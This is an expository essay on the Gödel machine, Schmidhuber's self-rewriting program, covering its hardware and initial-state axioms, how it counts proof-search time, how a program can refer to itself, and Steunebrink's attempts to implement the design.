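# The Gödel machine's axioms about its own hardware and proof-search time

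## An agent whose thinking takes time

The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a computer program that rewrites its own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2003 and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves. The program may replace any part of itself, but only after proving that the replacement will serve its goal better than carrying on unchanged. The proof starts from axioms about the program's hardware, its code and its goal. Searching for a proof takes time that the program could have used for something else.

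Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives an everyday example. It is 8.00 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. A robot whose goal includes avoiding hunger has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket in every detail, and if it does not leave now it will go hungry tonight. Suppose, for illustration, that the walk takes twenty minutes. If the robot spends five minutes finding a route that is two minutes shorter, it arrives three minutes later than if it had left at once. If it spends fifteen minutes finding the same route, it arrives at 8.33, after the shop has closed.

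Working out whether the search is worth its time also takes time. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, call this a paradox of planning about planning. They trace the wider problem back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, and to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who in 1991 defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss from the time spent computing. Their practical way around the paradox is to have a small neural network decide how long a much slower planner should run. One pass through that network takes so little computation that it hardly matters. The Gödel machine has no such fast layer above its proof search, but its proofs can refer to the search itself, including the time it takes.

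### A world that waits

Most theory about artificial agents avoids this difficulty by having the agent and its environment take turns. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gives a precise version of this model. In turn k, the agent produces an action, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment responds with a perception, part of which is a reward, and turn k + 1 begins. Hutter represents both sides as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One tape carries actions to the environment and another carries perceptions back. Each side also has a work tape for its own calculations, which the other side cannot read.

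The agent's computation therefore happens outside the environment. The environment receives only the action, so an action has the same effects whether it took a second or a thousand years to compute. In this model, the robot's clock stays at 8.00 until the robot takes its first step, so the shop will still be open however long the robot spends planning the perfect route.

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use "turn-based" for the arrangement in which the environment pauses while the agent selects an action, and the agent pauses until the next observation arrives. In their alternative, the agent and environment advance together, and the agent has exactly one time step to choose an action. Muppidi and colleagues let the agent decide how many steps to think for. Their environment advances at fixed intervals and applies whatever action the agent has ready, or a fallback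 (usually doing nothing) if it has none. An agent in such an environment is a procedure that runs in time rather than a function from situations to actions, and thinking longer changes the situation in which it acts.

The turn-taking assumption still shapes how developers train agents, and it can make them perform badly when the world doesn't pause. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model to play the video games Frogger and Snake, and measured time in tokens, the word fragments the model produces as it reasons. When they shortened the interval between game updates from 400 tokens to 50, a model trained only on games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97% of its reward. A model trained against a running clock, with two further changes to its training, lost 18% on familiar kinds of task and 31% on an unfamiliar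 one. Two simple games are too few to support a general figure, but they show that skill at reasoning in a paused world need not carry over to one that keeps moving.

### What three earlier designs do with computing time

Schmidhuber set the Gödel machine against three designs by Hutter, who worked at the same Swiss research institute, IDSIA.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is a definition of an ideal agent for an unknown environment. It gives every computable environment a prior weight, larger for environments that a shorter program can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the precise sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior. No program can calculate AIXI's choices exactly, so Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*,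 calls it more a formal definition than an algorithm. The definition also ignores computing time. For example, reading an RSA message without the key requires splitting a very large number into its two prime factors, which takes an extremely long time with any known method on an ordinary computer. The task is easy for AIXI because a short rule describes the solution and there is little to learn. In Hutter's words, "in AIXI we are not talking about computation time". The theory counts only turns, so *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) uses the term "interaction step" rather than "time step".

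AIXI(t,l), Hutter's computable variant, does most of its computation in a set-up phase before its first turn. It goes through every string of symbols up to a fixed length and keeps those that are valid proofs that a certain program never overestimates its own future reward. It discards programs longer than l bits. In each turn it then runs all the remaining programs for at most t steps each and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate. Each turn takes time of the order t·2^l, and the environment is paused throughout. The set-up time grows faster than 2^L, where L is the limit on proof length. If L is 100 bits, there are about 10^30 strings to check, which at a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years. The set-up time doesn't lower the agent's score, because no reward is at stake until the first turn. Schmidhuber describes a world in which the agent earns the most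 by pressing a lever over and over. If that world runs during the set-up phase, the agent loses the reward it could have earned by pressing the lever in that time.

HSEARCH is Schmidhuber's name for an algorithm that Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, designed for computing a given function, such as the product of two matrices. It spends a tenth of its time listing proofs, in search of programs that provably compute the function within a provable time limit. Another tenth goes on calculating those limits for the input x at hand, and the remaining eight tenths on running the program with the lowest limit so far. For any such program the total running time is at most

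5·t(x) + d·b(x) + c,

where t(x) is the program's proven time limit, b(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit, and c and d are constants that do not depend on x. The cost of finding the proof sits in c, which roughly doubles with every extra bit of proof. For a proof of 100 bits, one factor in c is already about 10^32. Schmidhuber writes that HSEARCH "ignores the costs of proof search", which is a little unfair, because Hutter's bound does include them. But HSEARCH aims at a running time that grows as slowly as possible with the size of the input, and by that standard a constant counts for nothing, however large. The cost of proof search is in the bill and not in the objective.

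### Theories, proofs and truth

AIXI(t,l), HSEARCH and the Gödel machine all depend on proofs in a formal theory. A formal theory consists of a precisely specified language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. An axiom is a statement that can be used without proof. A rule of inference permits a step from earlier statements to a new one. For instance, modus ponens leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule of inference. The last statement of a proof is a theorem.

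A computer can check a proof quickly and without understanding it. In Hutter's analysis, the checking time grows with the square of the proof's length. Finding a proof is much harder because the number of candidate strings doubles with each additional bit, so search time matters most in a machine of this kind.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true of the thing it describes. A sound theory is always consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, a theory whose only axiom is "every instruction on this chip takes one cycle" is consistent but unsound if multiplication takes three. Checking the theory's proofs would never expose the mistake, because every step in them is valid, so someone has to find it by timing the chip.

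Inconsistency is worse, because in standard logic an inconsistent theory proves every statement in its language, including that some ruinous code change is an improvement. A machine that acts on whatever it proves therefore needs at least a consistent theory.

### The Gödel machine in outline

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer with unusual software. It runs from cycle 1 to cycle T, where a cycle is one elementary hardware step. (Hutter uses "cycle" for a whole turn, however much computing it involves.) The software at any moment is the program p, and its initial version, p(1), divides the available time between a policy e, which acts on the environment, and a proof searcher, which tests one proof-producing program after another. p(1) also contains an axiom system A, a formal theory that describes the hardware, p(1) itself, the costs of actions and computations, whatever the designer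 knows about the environment, and a utility function u. The utility is typically the reward that the machine can expect from the present cycle through cycle T. The searcher looks for a target theorem, which states in essence that carrying out a particular rewrite at a specified cycle has higher utility than not doing so. If the searcher proves one with time left before that cycle, the machine carries out the rewrite. The rewrite may change the policy, the axioms or the proof searcher, whereas the proof searchers in AIXI(t,l) and HSEARCH stay as their designer wrote them.

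None of this adds theoretical computing power. In *Gödel Machine*, an undated Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber explains that any traditional computer becomes a Gödel machine once it has the right software, and that the limits Gödel found for theorem proving still apply. He also presents the design as a formal version of I. J. Good's informal 1965 remarks about an "intelligence explosion" in which machines improve themselves.

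The first version of Schmidhuber's technical report is dated 25 September 2003, and two revisions followed that year. Version 5 appeared in December 2006. A journal article, *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), came out in March 2009. It keeps the design, the main theorem and the supermarket example, but some of the changes in wording matter. Version 5 allows the machine to modify its axioms "to speed things up", and the article also requires the change to be provably useful according to the old axioms.

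The article also uses the term "embedded agent", but the term alone doesn't show that Schmidhuber put the machine's thinking inside the world. Hutter describes AIXI, too, as "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", although AIXI's calculations take up no time in that environment. Space-time embedding is a stricter notion, in which the environment itself stores the agent, can modify it and computes it. The Gödel machine has a better claim than AIXI to some kind of embedding, since its cycles pass while it searches and its axioms describe the resources each computation uses. This leaves open whether, and in what sense, its model of the world contains its own running time.

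The answer affects how much we can conclude from Schmidhuber's main result, the global optimality theorem. According to the theorem, any rewrite that the machine carries out is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. The theorem assumes that A is consistent, but a consistent theory can still be wrong about how long a computation takes, as the chip example shows. If the machine's knowledge of its own running time comes from A, it is unclear what the theorem guarantees.

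## How the hardware and the initial program are written as axioms

Axioms about a computer need a mathematical object to describe. Schmidhuber uses a string of bits, the state s, which holds everything stored in the machine: its programs, working memory, inputs, outputs and clock. s(t) is the state at cycle t, at the moment when the operation of cycle t − 1 has finished and that of cycle t has not yet begun. Everything outside the machine goes into a second variable, Env, whose form depends on the problem. The machine's state then follows a single law:

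s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1)), for every t > 1.

The transition function F gives the next state for every combination of present state and present environment. The circuitry fixes F, so a program can change the state but not F. The environment, Env, also changes from cycle to cycle, possibly at random and possibly in response to the machine's earlier outputs. It changes whether the machine spends the cycle on an action or on a line of proof.

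Four stretches of s have names:

- time holds the number of the current cycle in binary. It starts at 1, and the hardware adds one in each cycle. A rewrite can replace all of the machine's software but cannot touch this clock.
- x holds the latest input. It can change only after a program has executed a special instruction that requests input. Inputs should also arrive far enough apart for a program to copy one before the next replaces it.
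- y holds the output, for example a control signal for a robot's motors. At cycle 1 it is '0'.
- p holds the software, which at cycle 1 is p(1).

The axioms also need notation for particular bits of the state. For example, s[7:9](1) means bits 7 to 9 at cycle 1, and s[65](t) means bit 65 at cycle t.

### Six groups of axioms

Schmidhuber divides the axiom system A into six groups: hardware, reward, environment, uncertainty, initial-state and utility axioms.

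The hardware axioms describe F, that is, how each part of s other than the input can change from one cycle to the next. For a Turing machine, s encodes the tapes, the positions of the reading heads and the internal state, and F is the table that determines the next move. For a microprocessor, s encodes the contents of its storage and registers. One of these registers is the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the instruction to execute next. Schmidhuber gives an example of an axiom about the instruction pointer of a 64-bit machine:

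∀t ∀n : [(n < 2^64 − 1) ∧ (n > 0) ∧ (t > 1) ∧ (t < T) ∧ (string2num(s[1:64](t)) = n) ∧ (s[65](t) = '0')] → (string2num(s[1:64](t + 1)) = n + 1)

Piece by piece, it reads:

| Symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| ∀t ∀n : | For every cycle t and every number n, |
| (n < 2^64 − 1) ∧ (n > 0) | if n is above zero and below the largest number that fits into 64 bits, |
| ∧ (t > 1) ∧ (t < T) | and t comes after the first cycle of the machine's life and before the last, |
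| ∧ (string2num(s[1:64](t)) = n) | and the first 64 bits of the state, read as a number, equal n at cycle t, |
| ∧ (s[65](t) = '0') | and bit 65 is 0, which means that the program is not jumping to another address, |
| → (string2num(s[1:64](t + 1)) = n + 1) | then one cycle later the first 64 bits, read as a number, equal n + 1. |

In short, the pointer goes up by one in each cycle unless the program jumps or the pointer has run out of room.

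The example covers only the ordinary case. A full description needs further axioms for where a jump leads, for a pointer at zero or at its maximum, and for the step from cycle 1 to cycle 2, which the condition t > 1 leaves out. The example also has the pointer move on in every cycle, so every instruction takes exactly one cycle, which is false of a chip where multiplication takes several. Schmidhuber writes that one can fully axiomatise any abstract hardware model this way. That seems right, though a real chip may differ from its model.

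The initial-state axioms give the contents of memory at cycle 1. They all have the same simple form, for example s[7:9](1) = '010'. Since p(1) is part of s(1), these axioms include the machine's own initial code.

The environment axioms restrict which inputs can follow which outputs. A cautious designer might assume only that the environment follows some unknown probability distribution μ from a large set M, such as the set of all computable distributions. A stronger assumption is that the current input always reveals the full state of the environment, as the board does in noughts and crosses. In the strongest case, the designer knows exactly how the environment will develop and states this in the axioms.

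The uncertainty axioms, which Schmidhuber groups with axioms about strings, are standard mathematics: arithmetic, calculus, probability theory and statistics. With the hardware and environment axioms, they allow proofs about events that are likely but not certain. Schmidhuber gives the example of a theorem that applies if bits 5 to 9 of the state are 01011, five particular input bits are all 0, and more than 15,597 cycles of life remain. Under those conditions, at some cycle within the next 15,597, another part of the input will be 011011 with a probability above 99.8%. The two remaining groups, the reward and utility axioms, assign costs and values to events and define the machine's goal.

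### A machine of four bits

A very small machine shows how the axioms work together. It has four bits and no clock, input or output, so F depends on s alone. Bit 1 is the instruction pointer, bits 2 and 3 are a program of two one-bit instructions, and bit 4 is data. The instruction '1' flips the data bit and the instruction '0' leaves it alone. When the pointer is 0 the hardware executes bit 2, and when the pointer is 1 it executes bit 3. Six hardware axioms describe this for every cycle t:

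1. s[1](t + 1) = 1 − s[1](t).
2. s[2](t + 1) = s[2](t) and s[3](t + 1) = s[3](t).
3. If s[1](t) = 0 and s[2](t) = 1, then s[4](t + 1) = 1 − s[4](t).
4. If s[1](t) = 0 and s[2](t) = 0, then s[4](t + 1) = s[4](t).
5. If s[1](t) = 1 and s[3](t) = 1, then s[4](t + 1) = 1 − s[4](t).
6. If s[1](t) = 1 and s[3](t) = 0, then s[4](t + 1) = s[4](t).

One initial-state axiom completes the description: s[1:4](1) = '0100'. The state three cycles later now follows.

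| Cycle | Pointer | Program | Data | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Initial-state axiom |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | The pointer was 0 and bit 2 is '1', so the data bit flips (axiom 3) |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 1 | The pointer was 1 and bit 3 is '0', so the data bit stays (axiom 6) |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | The pointer was 0 and bit 2 is '1', so the data bit flips (axiom 3) |

So s[1:4](4) = '1100'.

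The derivation needs Axiom 2, even though it looks obvious, because the data bit at cycle 3 depends on the program at cycle 2, and nothing else in the theory rules out that the program has changed by then. A description of what an action changes is of little use without a description of what it leaves unchanged, which AI researchers call the frame problem. For a machine with billions of bits, the designer needs a general rule that covers all the bits an instruction does not change.

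Proving what the machine does at each step is much slower than running it. In the example, a formal version of the table needs at least twelve lines, one for each of the four bits in each of the three new states, and more lines to substitute particular numbers for t. The hardware reaches the last of these states in three cycles.

But a proof doesn't have to go step by step. One cycle later the state is '0100' again, the same as at cycle 1. Each state determines the next, so the machine repeats the same four states forever, and at cycle 1,000,001 the state is once more '0100'. A short proof by mathematical induction establishes this without working through a million steps. To prove anything useful about the rest of its run, a Gödel machine needs proofs of this kind, which cover many future cycles with much less computation than running them would take.

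### How a program can contain its own description

p(1) contains A, and A describes p(1). It may look as if p(1) must therefore contain a description of itself, which contains another description, and so on without end. Storing a plain copy certainly doesn't work, because a program of a million bits has no room for a million-bit copy of itself and anything else besides.

Schmidhuber deals with this in two sentences, by pointing out that software can include a program that prints the software. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. There is a version in English:

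Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Following this instruction reproduces the original line exactly. The words in quotation marks are only half of the line, so the line does not contain a copy of itself. Half is enough because the reader uses those words twice, once as an instruction and once as quoted material.

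A Gödel machine can use the same method. p(1) stores its long parts once and adds a short routine that can rebuild any stretch of s(1) from them. A then needs only a rule that produces, on request, the axiom for bits m to n at cycle 1, rather than a list of every bit of the initial memory. Schmidhuber describes the initial-state axioms this way, as information about how to reconstruct s(1) or parts of it.

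A program can do more with its own text than print it. In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case traces self-referential programs back to the logician Stephen Kleene, and names Gödel, with his self-referential sentences of arithmetic, as Kleene's predecessor. Let f(z, x) be any computation that uses a program text z and an input x. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program e that, given any x, computes f(e, x), using its own text in place of z.

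The construction takes three steps:

1. For any program q, let D(q) be the program that takes an input x and runs q on the pair (q, x). Producing D(q) only requires pasting the text of q into a fixed template.
2. Let g be the program that takes a pair (q, x) and computes f(D(q), x).
3. Let e be D(g). Given x, e runs g on the pair (g, x), and g computes f(D(g), x). Since D(g) is e, the result is f(e, x).

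Searching for proofs about a given program is a computable task, so there is a proof searcher that searches for proofs about itself. An initial-state axiom only states the values of bits, for instance that bit 7 was 0 at cycle 1. It does not include the much stronger claim that the axiom system A is true, or even consistent.

F, s(1) and the inputs together determine every later state of the machine. Even with the full text of the program, though, working out what it will do can take as long as waiting for it to run, or longer.

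Kleene's theorem even rules out a general shortcut. Suppose a subroutine could predict, within 500,000 cycles, which bit any given program will output at cycle 1,000,000. Someone could then write a program that obtains its own text, calls the subroutine on it and outputs the opposite bit at cycle 1,000,000. The subroutine would be wrong about that program, so no such subroutine exists. Shortcuts still exist for particular programs, as the four-bit machine shows. How much a Gödel machine can prove about itself with little computation therefore depends on how regular its behaviour is, even though it has a complete description of itself.

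### The instructions that build a proof

The proof searcher tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A proof technique can read any part of s. It has a scratch area for temporary results, which the searcher empties before each test, and it has six special instructions:

- get-axiom(n) adds the n-th axiom of A to the proof.
- apply-rule(k, m, n) takes inference rule number k, tries it on theorems m and n of the proof so far, and adds what follows. If the rule does not fit those theorems, the searcher abandons the proof technique.
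- delete-theorem(m) removes the m-th theorem to free memory. Later steps can no longer use it.
- set-switchprog(m, n) copies bits m to n of the scratch area into switchprog, which makes them the candidate rewrite.
- check() tests whether the last theorem is a target theorem. If it is, and enough time remains, check() hands control to switchprog.
- state2theorem(m, n) reads bits m to n of the machine's memory and adds a theorem about them.

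Schmidhuber calls all six instructions "*proof*-modifying", although set-switchprog and check() leave the proof unchanged. Nothing else can write to the proof, so a proof technique can waste time or search in a useless direction, but it cannot insert a line that the rules do not allow. The machine therefore never has to verify a finished proof.

Schmidhuber's example of an inference rule is modus ponens combined with unification, which means filling in variables until two statements match. On the four-bit machine, a proof technique could use get-axiom to fetch the initial-state axiom and hardware axiom 3. It could then use apply-rule to set t to 1 and conclude that s[4](2) = 1.

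### Turning a memory reading into a theorem

In an ordinary formal theory, every theorem follows from the axioms. The state2theorem instruction is different because it adds a theorem based on a reading of the machine's memory. Schmidhuber gives two reasons for allowing this.

The axioms cannot determine every value in the machine's state. If someone outside the four-bit machine could set its data bit with a switch, no derivation from the initial state would give that bit's value, and the machine would have to read the bit. The same is true of any input a Gödel machine receives through x.

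The other reason is speed. Once a program has run on the machine, its result is already in memory. Deriving the result from s(1) could require proving what happened in every cycle the machine has run so far. Schmidhuber argues that the computation has already shown the theorem to be true, and that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does.

The resulting theorem has the same form as an initial-state axiom, except that the cycle is a recent one. In Schmidhuber's example, a proof technique calls state2theorem(6, 9) at cycle 7,770,000 and gets

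s[6:9](7775555) = '1001'.

The difference of 5,555 cycles is the time the instruction takes to check whether it can read the bits safely and to get the current time. On a processor that runs a billion cycles per second, this is about 5.6 microseconds.

The theorem that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555 remains true even if a program later overwrites them. Without the time stamp, overwriting the bits would leave a false statement in the proof. Because the theorem describes only the past, the proof technique has to use the hardware axioms to derive later states from this one before it can conclude anything about the present or future, and the machine keeps running while it does so.

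The clock is hard to read for the same reason. Suppose a mileage counter turns from 1999 to 2000 while someone reads it digit by digit from the left. They might read the 1 before the change and the three zeros after it, and get 1000, which the counter never showed. A binary clock that ticks every cycle can be misread in the same way, because any program that reads it takes many cycles. Schmidhuber's procedure reads leading bits of the clock until it has a label that is certain to be recent and correct. It doesn't need the exact cycle at which it read each memory bit. If bits 6 to 9 don't change during the procedure, the theorem is true for every cycle in that stretch, so one label certain to fall within it is enough.

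The method therefore works only if the bits stay the same while they are copied, and some cannot. The instruction pointer changes with practically every instruction, including those that read it, so it changes many times while a program copies 64 bits. Schmidhuber suggests that the hardware could save the values of such fast-changing variables every c cycles in a reserved part of s, where a variant of state2theorem could read them. This helps with the pointer but not with the reading procedure's own temporary variables. For example, the variable that records how far the procedure has copied may lie in the stretch of memory it is copying.

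So state2theorem first uses a fixed routine in p(1) to check whether the requested bits might change if the rest of the instruction read them. If they might, or if m and n are out of range, the instruction does nothing further. Otherwise it adds the theorem.

The machine can sometimes deduce a value that it cannot read. For example, a proof technique can sometimes analyse the running code and deduce where the instruction pointer must be, or must have been, at a certain cycle. Other values can be neither read nor deduced. Schmidhuber compares these limits to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since in both cases the measurement disturbs what it measures. The comparison is loose, because the disturbance here arises only when the program doing the reading shares memory with what it reads. An engineer with a separate measuring device could record the pointer at every cycle without disturbing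 it.

state2theorem also changes what the machine's proofs rest on. Its theorems depend on the memory and the reading routine working properly, and not on A. If the hardware axioms are false, a reading can contradict something that the machine has derived from them.

### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at IDSIA, worked with Schmidhuber on turning the design into a working program. They described the project in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, published in the proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011). They knew of no earlier full implementation, and they found three obstacles to one in the original specification. First, the utility function adds up rewards over future time steps, which is hard to program. Second, the target theorem compares a future in which a single bit, switchbit, is 1 with one in which it is 0, but the formula does not show that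 this bit decides whether switchprog runs. Third, the specification does not make clear how s encodes the environment, the probabilities, the length of the machine's life and the rewards.

Their solution describes the machine's future as a continuation, a term from programming-language theory for a representation of what a program still has to do. A continuation might be "do A, then do B, then do C or D depending on the result of B", where C and D need not be specified until B has finished. In the new version, the utility function takes a state and a continuation and gives the expected utility of running the continuation in that state. It recursively adds the reward in the present state to the expected utility of whatever follows the next instruction, and stops when nothing follows. Each continuation therefore comes with a list of the states and continuations that could result from its first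 instruction, and their probabilities. This list serves the same purpose as the transition function F, but at the level of program instructions.

The new target theorem compares two continuations. One waits until cycle t and then runs switchprog, so the rewrite now appears in the formula. The other calls the scheduler, the routine that divides time between the policy and the proof searcher, and the machine continues as before. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also specify that both halves must use the machine's current utility function. If the machine took the function from the state being evaluated, it could make any rewrite look good by changing the function.

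The drawback of this change is that a step no longer corresponds to a clock cycle. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber write that "time steps" in the utility function really means the execution of elementary instructions. Counting instructions is equivalent to counting cycles only if every instruction takes the same amount of time. In the new formula, the clock appears only in the instruction to wait until t.

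They propose two ways to look for a proof. A bottom-up searcher, as in the original design, generates theorems from axioms and checks whether one of them has the right form. A top-down searcher starts from a candidate rewrite. It chooses a time t far enough ahead to allow for the evaluation, copies the current state, and runs the copy with and without the rewrite until it can tell which is better or until t has passed. A bad candidate does no damage because it runs only on the copy. But simulating decades of future operation on the same computer would take decades, so the top-down searcher also needs a way to settle the comparison early.

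The tools that existed in 2011 were a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) and a special language in which programs could inspect and change themselves. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber mention a simpler route through meta-circular evaluators, which are interpreters written in the language they interpret. Running the scheduler inside two nested meta-circular evaluators would give it complete access to itself, though very inefficiently. They thought that a Gödel machine should eventually run in assembly language, the low-level code of a real processor, so that it could work with any compiled program. Programs at that level can already read and change themselves, because code and data share the same memory. They still lacked "an axiomatic encoding of the instruction set", meaning the hardware axioms.

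The two followed this with a longer chapter, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, in the book *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). It covers the theory of self-reflective systems, nested meta-circular evaluators and a functional self-reflective system. In their *Introduction*, the book's editors, Wang and Goertzel, present it as a formal model that is optimal under certain assumptions.

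By 2013, Steunebrink had a self-reflective system called Sleight, which he described in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview with Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, and MIRI was collaborating on the project. Sleight translates Scheme programs into its own code and runs them on a virtual machine. A running program can inspect and change the virtual machine's registers, including the values of all variables and the call stack, which lists the procedures still in progress. Since Sleight stores all code in variables, a program can also read and change its own source while it runs. A program can cripple itself this way, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

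Earlier self-reflective languages had their own regress. In what their designers called a reflective tower, an interpreter runs each program, another runs that interpreter, and so on without end. Steunebrink objected that if there is always another level to inspect, the meaning of the whole system is either circular or without foundation. Sleight instead has one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, a design Steunebrink calls a "reflective bungalow". To go up a level, it takes a state off the stack and continues from there, and to go down, it puts the current state on the stack.

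Sleight also deals with the problem of variables that change while a program reads them. It divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gives about 50 million opportunities per second on an ordinary desktop computer. By default, inspecting a process interrupts it, so the reading program sees a fixed snapshot that includes the instruction pointer. The programmer can also let the process resume at once and be observed as it changes, even by itself. The snapshot avoids the problem of Schmidhuber's unreadable variables, but the process stops while the outside world continues to change.

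Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection at any time solved, but the description that the machine would use in its proofs was still unfinished. In his interview with Muehlhauser, he was working on encoding Sleight's operational semantics, the rules that determine what each instruction does, in a program that Sleight itself runs. He called these rules extremely simple but saw possible theoretical hurdles, including Löb's theorem, which limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they usually assume that the data stay the same during a proof search, and here the data include the prover's own changing state.

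A finished encoding would have given a proof searcher the rules of the virtual machine, which take the place of the hardware for Sleight's programs. These rules specify what each instruction does. To work out how long a proof takes, the searcher would also need axioms for how long each instruction takes on the computer running the virtual machine.

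## How time spent proving is counted

With the right hardware axioms, a Gödel machine can work out how many cycles a computation takes. Whether those cycles are worth spending depends on its goal, which the axioms express as a utility function u. Schmidhuber's standard choice is

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here r(τ) is the reward at cycle τ, a number that the machine receives as part of its input. The sum runs from the present cycle (time) to the last cycle of the machine's life (T). Future rewards are usually uncertain, so E_μ takes their expected value, the average over all possible futures weighted by their probability under μ, the distribution that governs the environment. The part after the vertical bar restricts the average to futures that start from the present state s and environment Env. If the designer knows only that μ belongs to some set M,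 a proof about u presumably has to hold for every distribution in M.

Suppose a machine lives for ten cycles. It will receive a reward of 2 at cycle 6, and has an even chance of a reward of 4 at cycle 9. At cycle 1, u is 2 + ½ × 4 = 4. At cycle 7, u is ½ × 4 = 2, because the first reward is in the past.

The cycles that the machine has already used on a proof are gone whether or not it carries out the rewrite, so they don't affect the comparison between rewriting and not rewriting. The searching that the machine has yet to do can affect that comparison.

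### Where the cost comes from

The simplest way proof search reduces reward is by using up part of the machine's finite life. If the policy e earns 1 unit of reward in every cycle it runs, then spending 1,000 cycles on proof search forfeits 1,000 units. No axiom has to penalize searching, because the sum already contains fewer rewards.

How long the machine lives may depend on what it does. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots to refuel. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, and it dies when the tank is empty, when it falls off a cliff, or after 100 years at the latest. Three hours of thinking use at least three litres, which may be fatal far from a depot. In another example, a machine with a known life of 100 years spends the first ten building faster hardware for itself. If it gets no reward in those ten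 years, the new hardware must raise its yearly reward by more than a ninth to increase its lifetime total.

Computation can also have a price of its own. The reward axioms can assign a cost to every hardware instruction and to every physical action, and they define how costs and rewards add up over the machine's life. Schmidhuber's 2009 article gives an example of a reward axiom, for a machine in which only external inputs can change bits 17 and 18:

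∀t₁ ∀t₂ : [(t₁ < t₂) ∧ (t₁ ≥ 1) ∧ (t₂ ≤ T) ∧ (s[17:18](t₂) = '11')] → [R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3]

R(t₁, t₂) is the total reward between cycles t₁ and t₂, so the axiom adds 3 to the total whenever the two bits are 11. An axiom of the same form could subtract reward for executing an instruction.

Schmidhuber's texts differ on whether such charges always count. In the 2003 version of the report, he writes that utility "may take into account" the resources that proof search is expected to use. In *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005), he writes that it does so "automatically". The weaker wording fits charges per instruction better, because the standard formula for u adds up only rewards. A charge therefore counts only if the designer includes it in r or subtracts it from the sum.

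Penalizing a Gödel machine for each instruction it executes may not affect its choices. If the hardware executes one instruction per cycle and every instruction carries the same penalty, a machine that searches for proofs until cycle T incurs the same total penalty as one that presses a lever until cycle T. The penalty then cancels out when the two are compared. It makes a difference only if some instructions carry a larger penalty than others, for example because idling uses less electricity, or if one course of action gives the machine a longer lifetime.

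Search time also affects the value of the waiting alternative, in which the machine leaves p unchanged and keeps acting and searching. What the machine gains by waiting depends on which rewrites its searcher would find later, and when. Suppose it now earns 1 unit per cycle and has found a rewrite that would earn 2. If it waits, the searcher will find another rewrite d cycles from now that would earn 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that either rewrite deletes the searcher, so the machine can carry out only one of them. With L cycles of life left, the totals are:

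- switching now: 2L
- waiting: d + 3(L − d) = 3L − 2d

If the machine has L cycles left and the search for the better rewrite takes d cycles, waiting is better when d is less than L/2. With a million cycles left, the machine should wait if the search takes 400,000 cycles and switch now if it takes 600,000. The searcher's speed therefore affects the decision even though neither rewrite involves further search. To compare the two options, the machine needs axioms from which it can derive how its own searcher will behave.

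### The same delay under different goals

Schmidhuber allows any utility function the designer can write in the formal language. It might measure worst-case rather than average reward, or reward per time interval. How much a delay lowers utility depends greatly on this choice, as two of his examples show.

In one example, the machine has to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, according to which adding two primes can give any even number above 2. If the machine finishes finding and checking its first proof either way at cycle t, it earns 1/t. A proof at cycle 1,000 earns 0.001, and a proof at cycle 2,000 earns half as much. But if the proof would have come at cycle 1,000,000, the same delay of 1,000 cycles reduces the reward by only about 0.1%. Improving the search before continuing it is therefore worthwhile if enough of the search remains. For example, if finding and installing a change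 that doubles the searcher's speed takes 1,000 cycles, the change increases the reward whenever the rest of the search would have taken more than 2,000 cycles.

In the other example, the machine receives a map of many points joined by lines of various lengths, and has to find a short round trip through all of them. The only reward comes at cycle T, and is 1 divided by the length of the best route found so far, or 0 if there is none. A route of length 400 gives a reward of 0.0025 whether the machine finds it at cycle 10 or just before the end. Time matters only because it limits how many routes the machine can examine. The machine could spend nine tenths of its life improving its search method, without examining any routes, and still get a higher reward if the new method then finds a better route in the last tenth than the old one would have found in a whole life.

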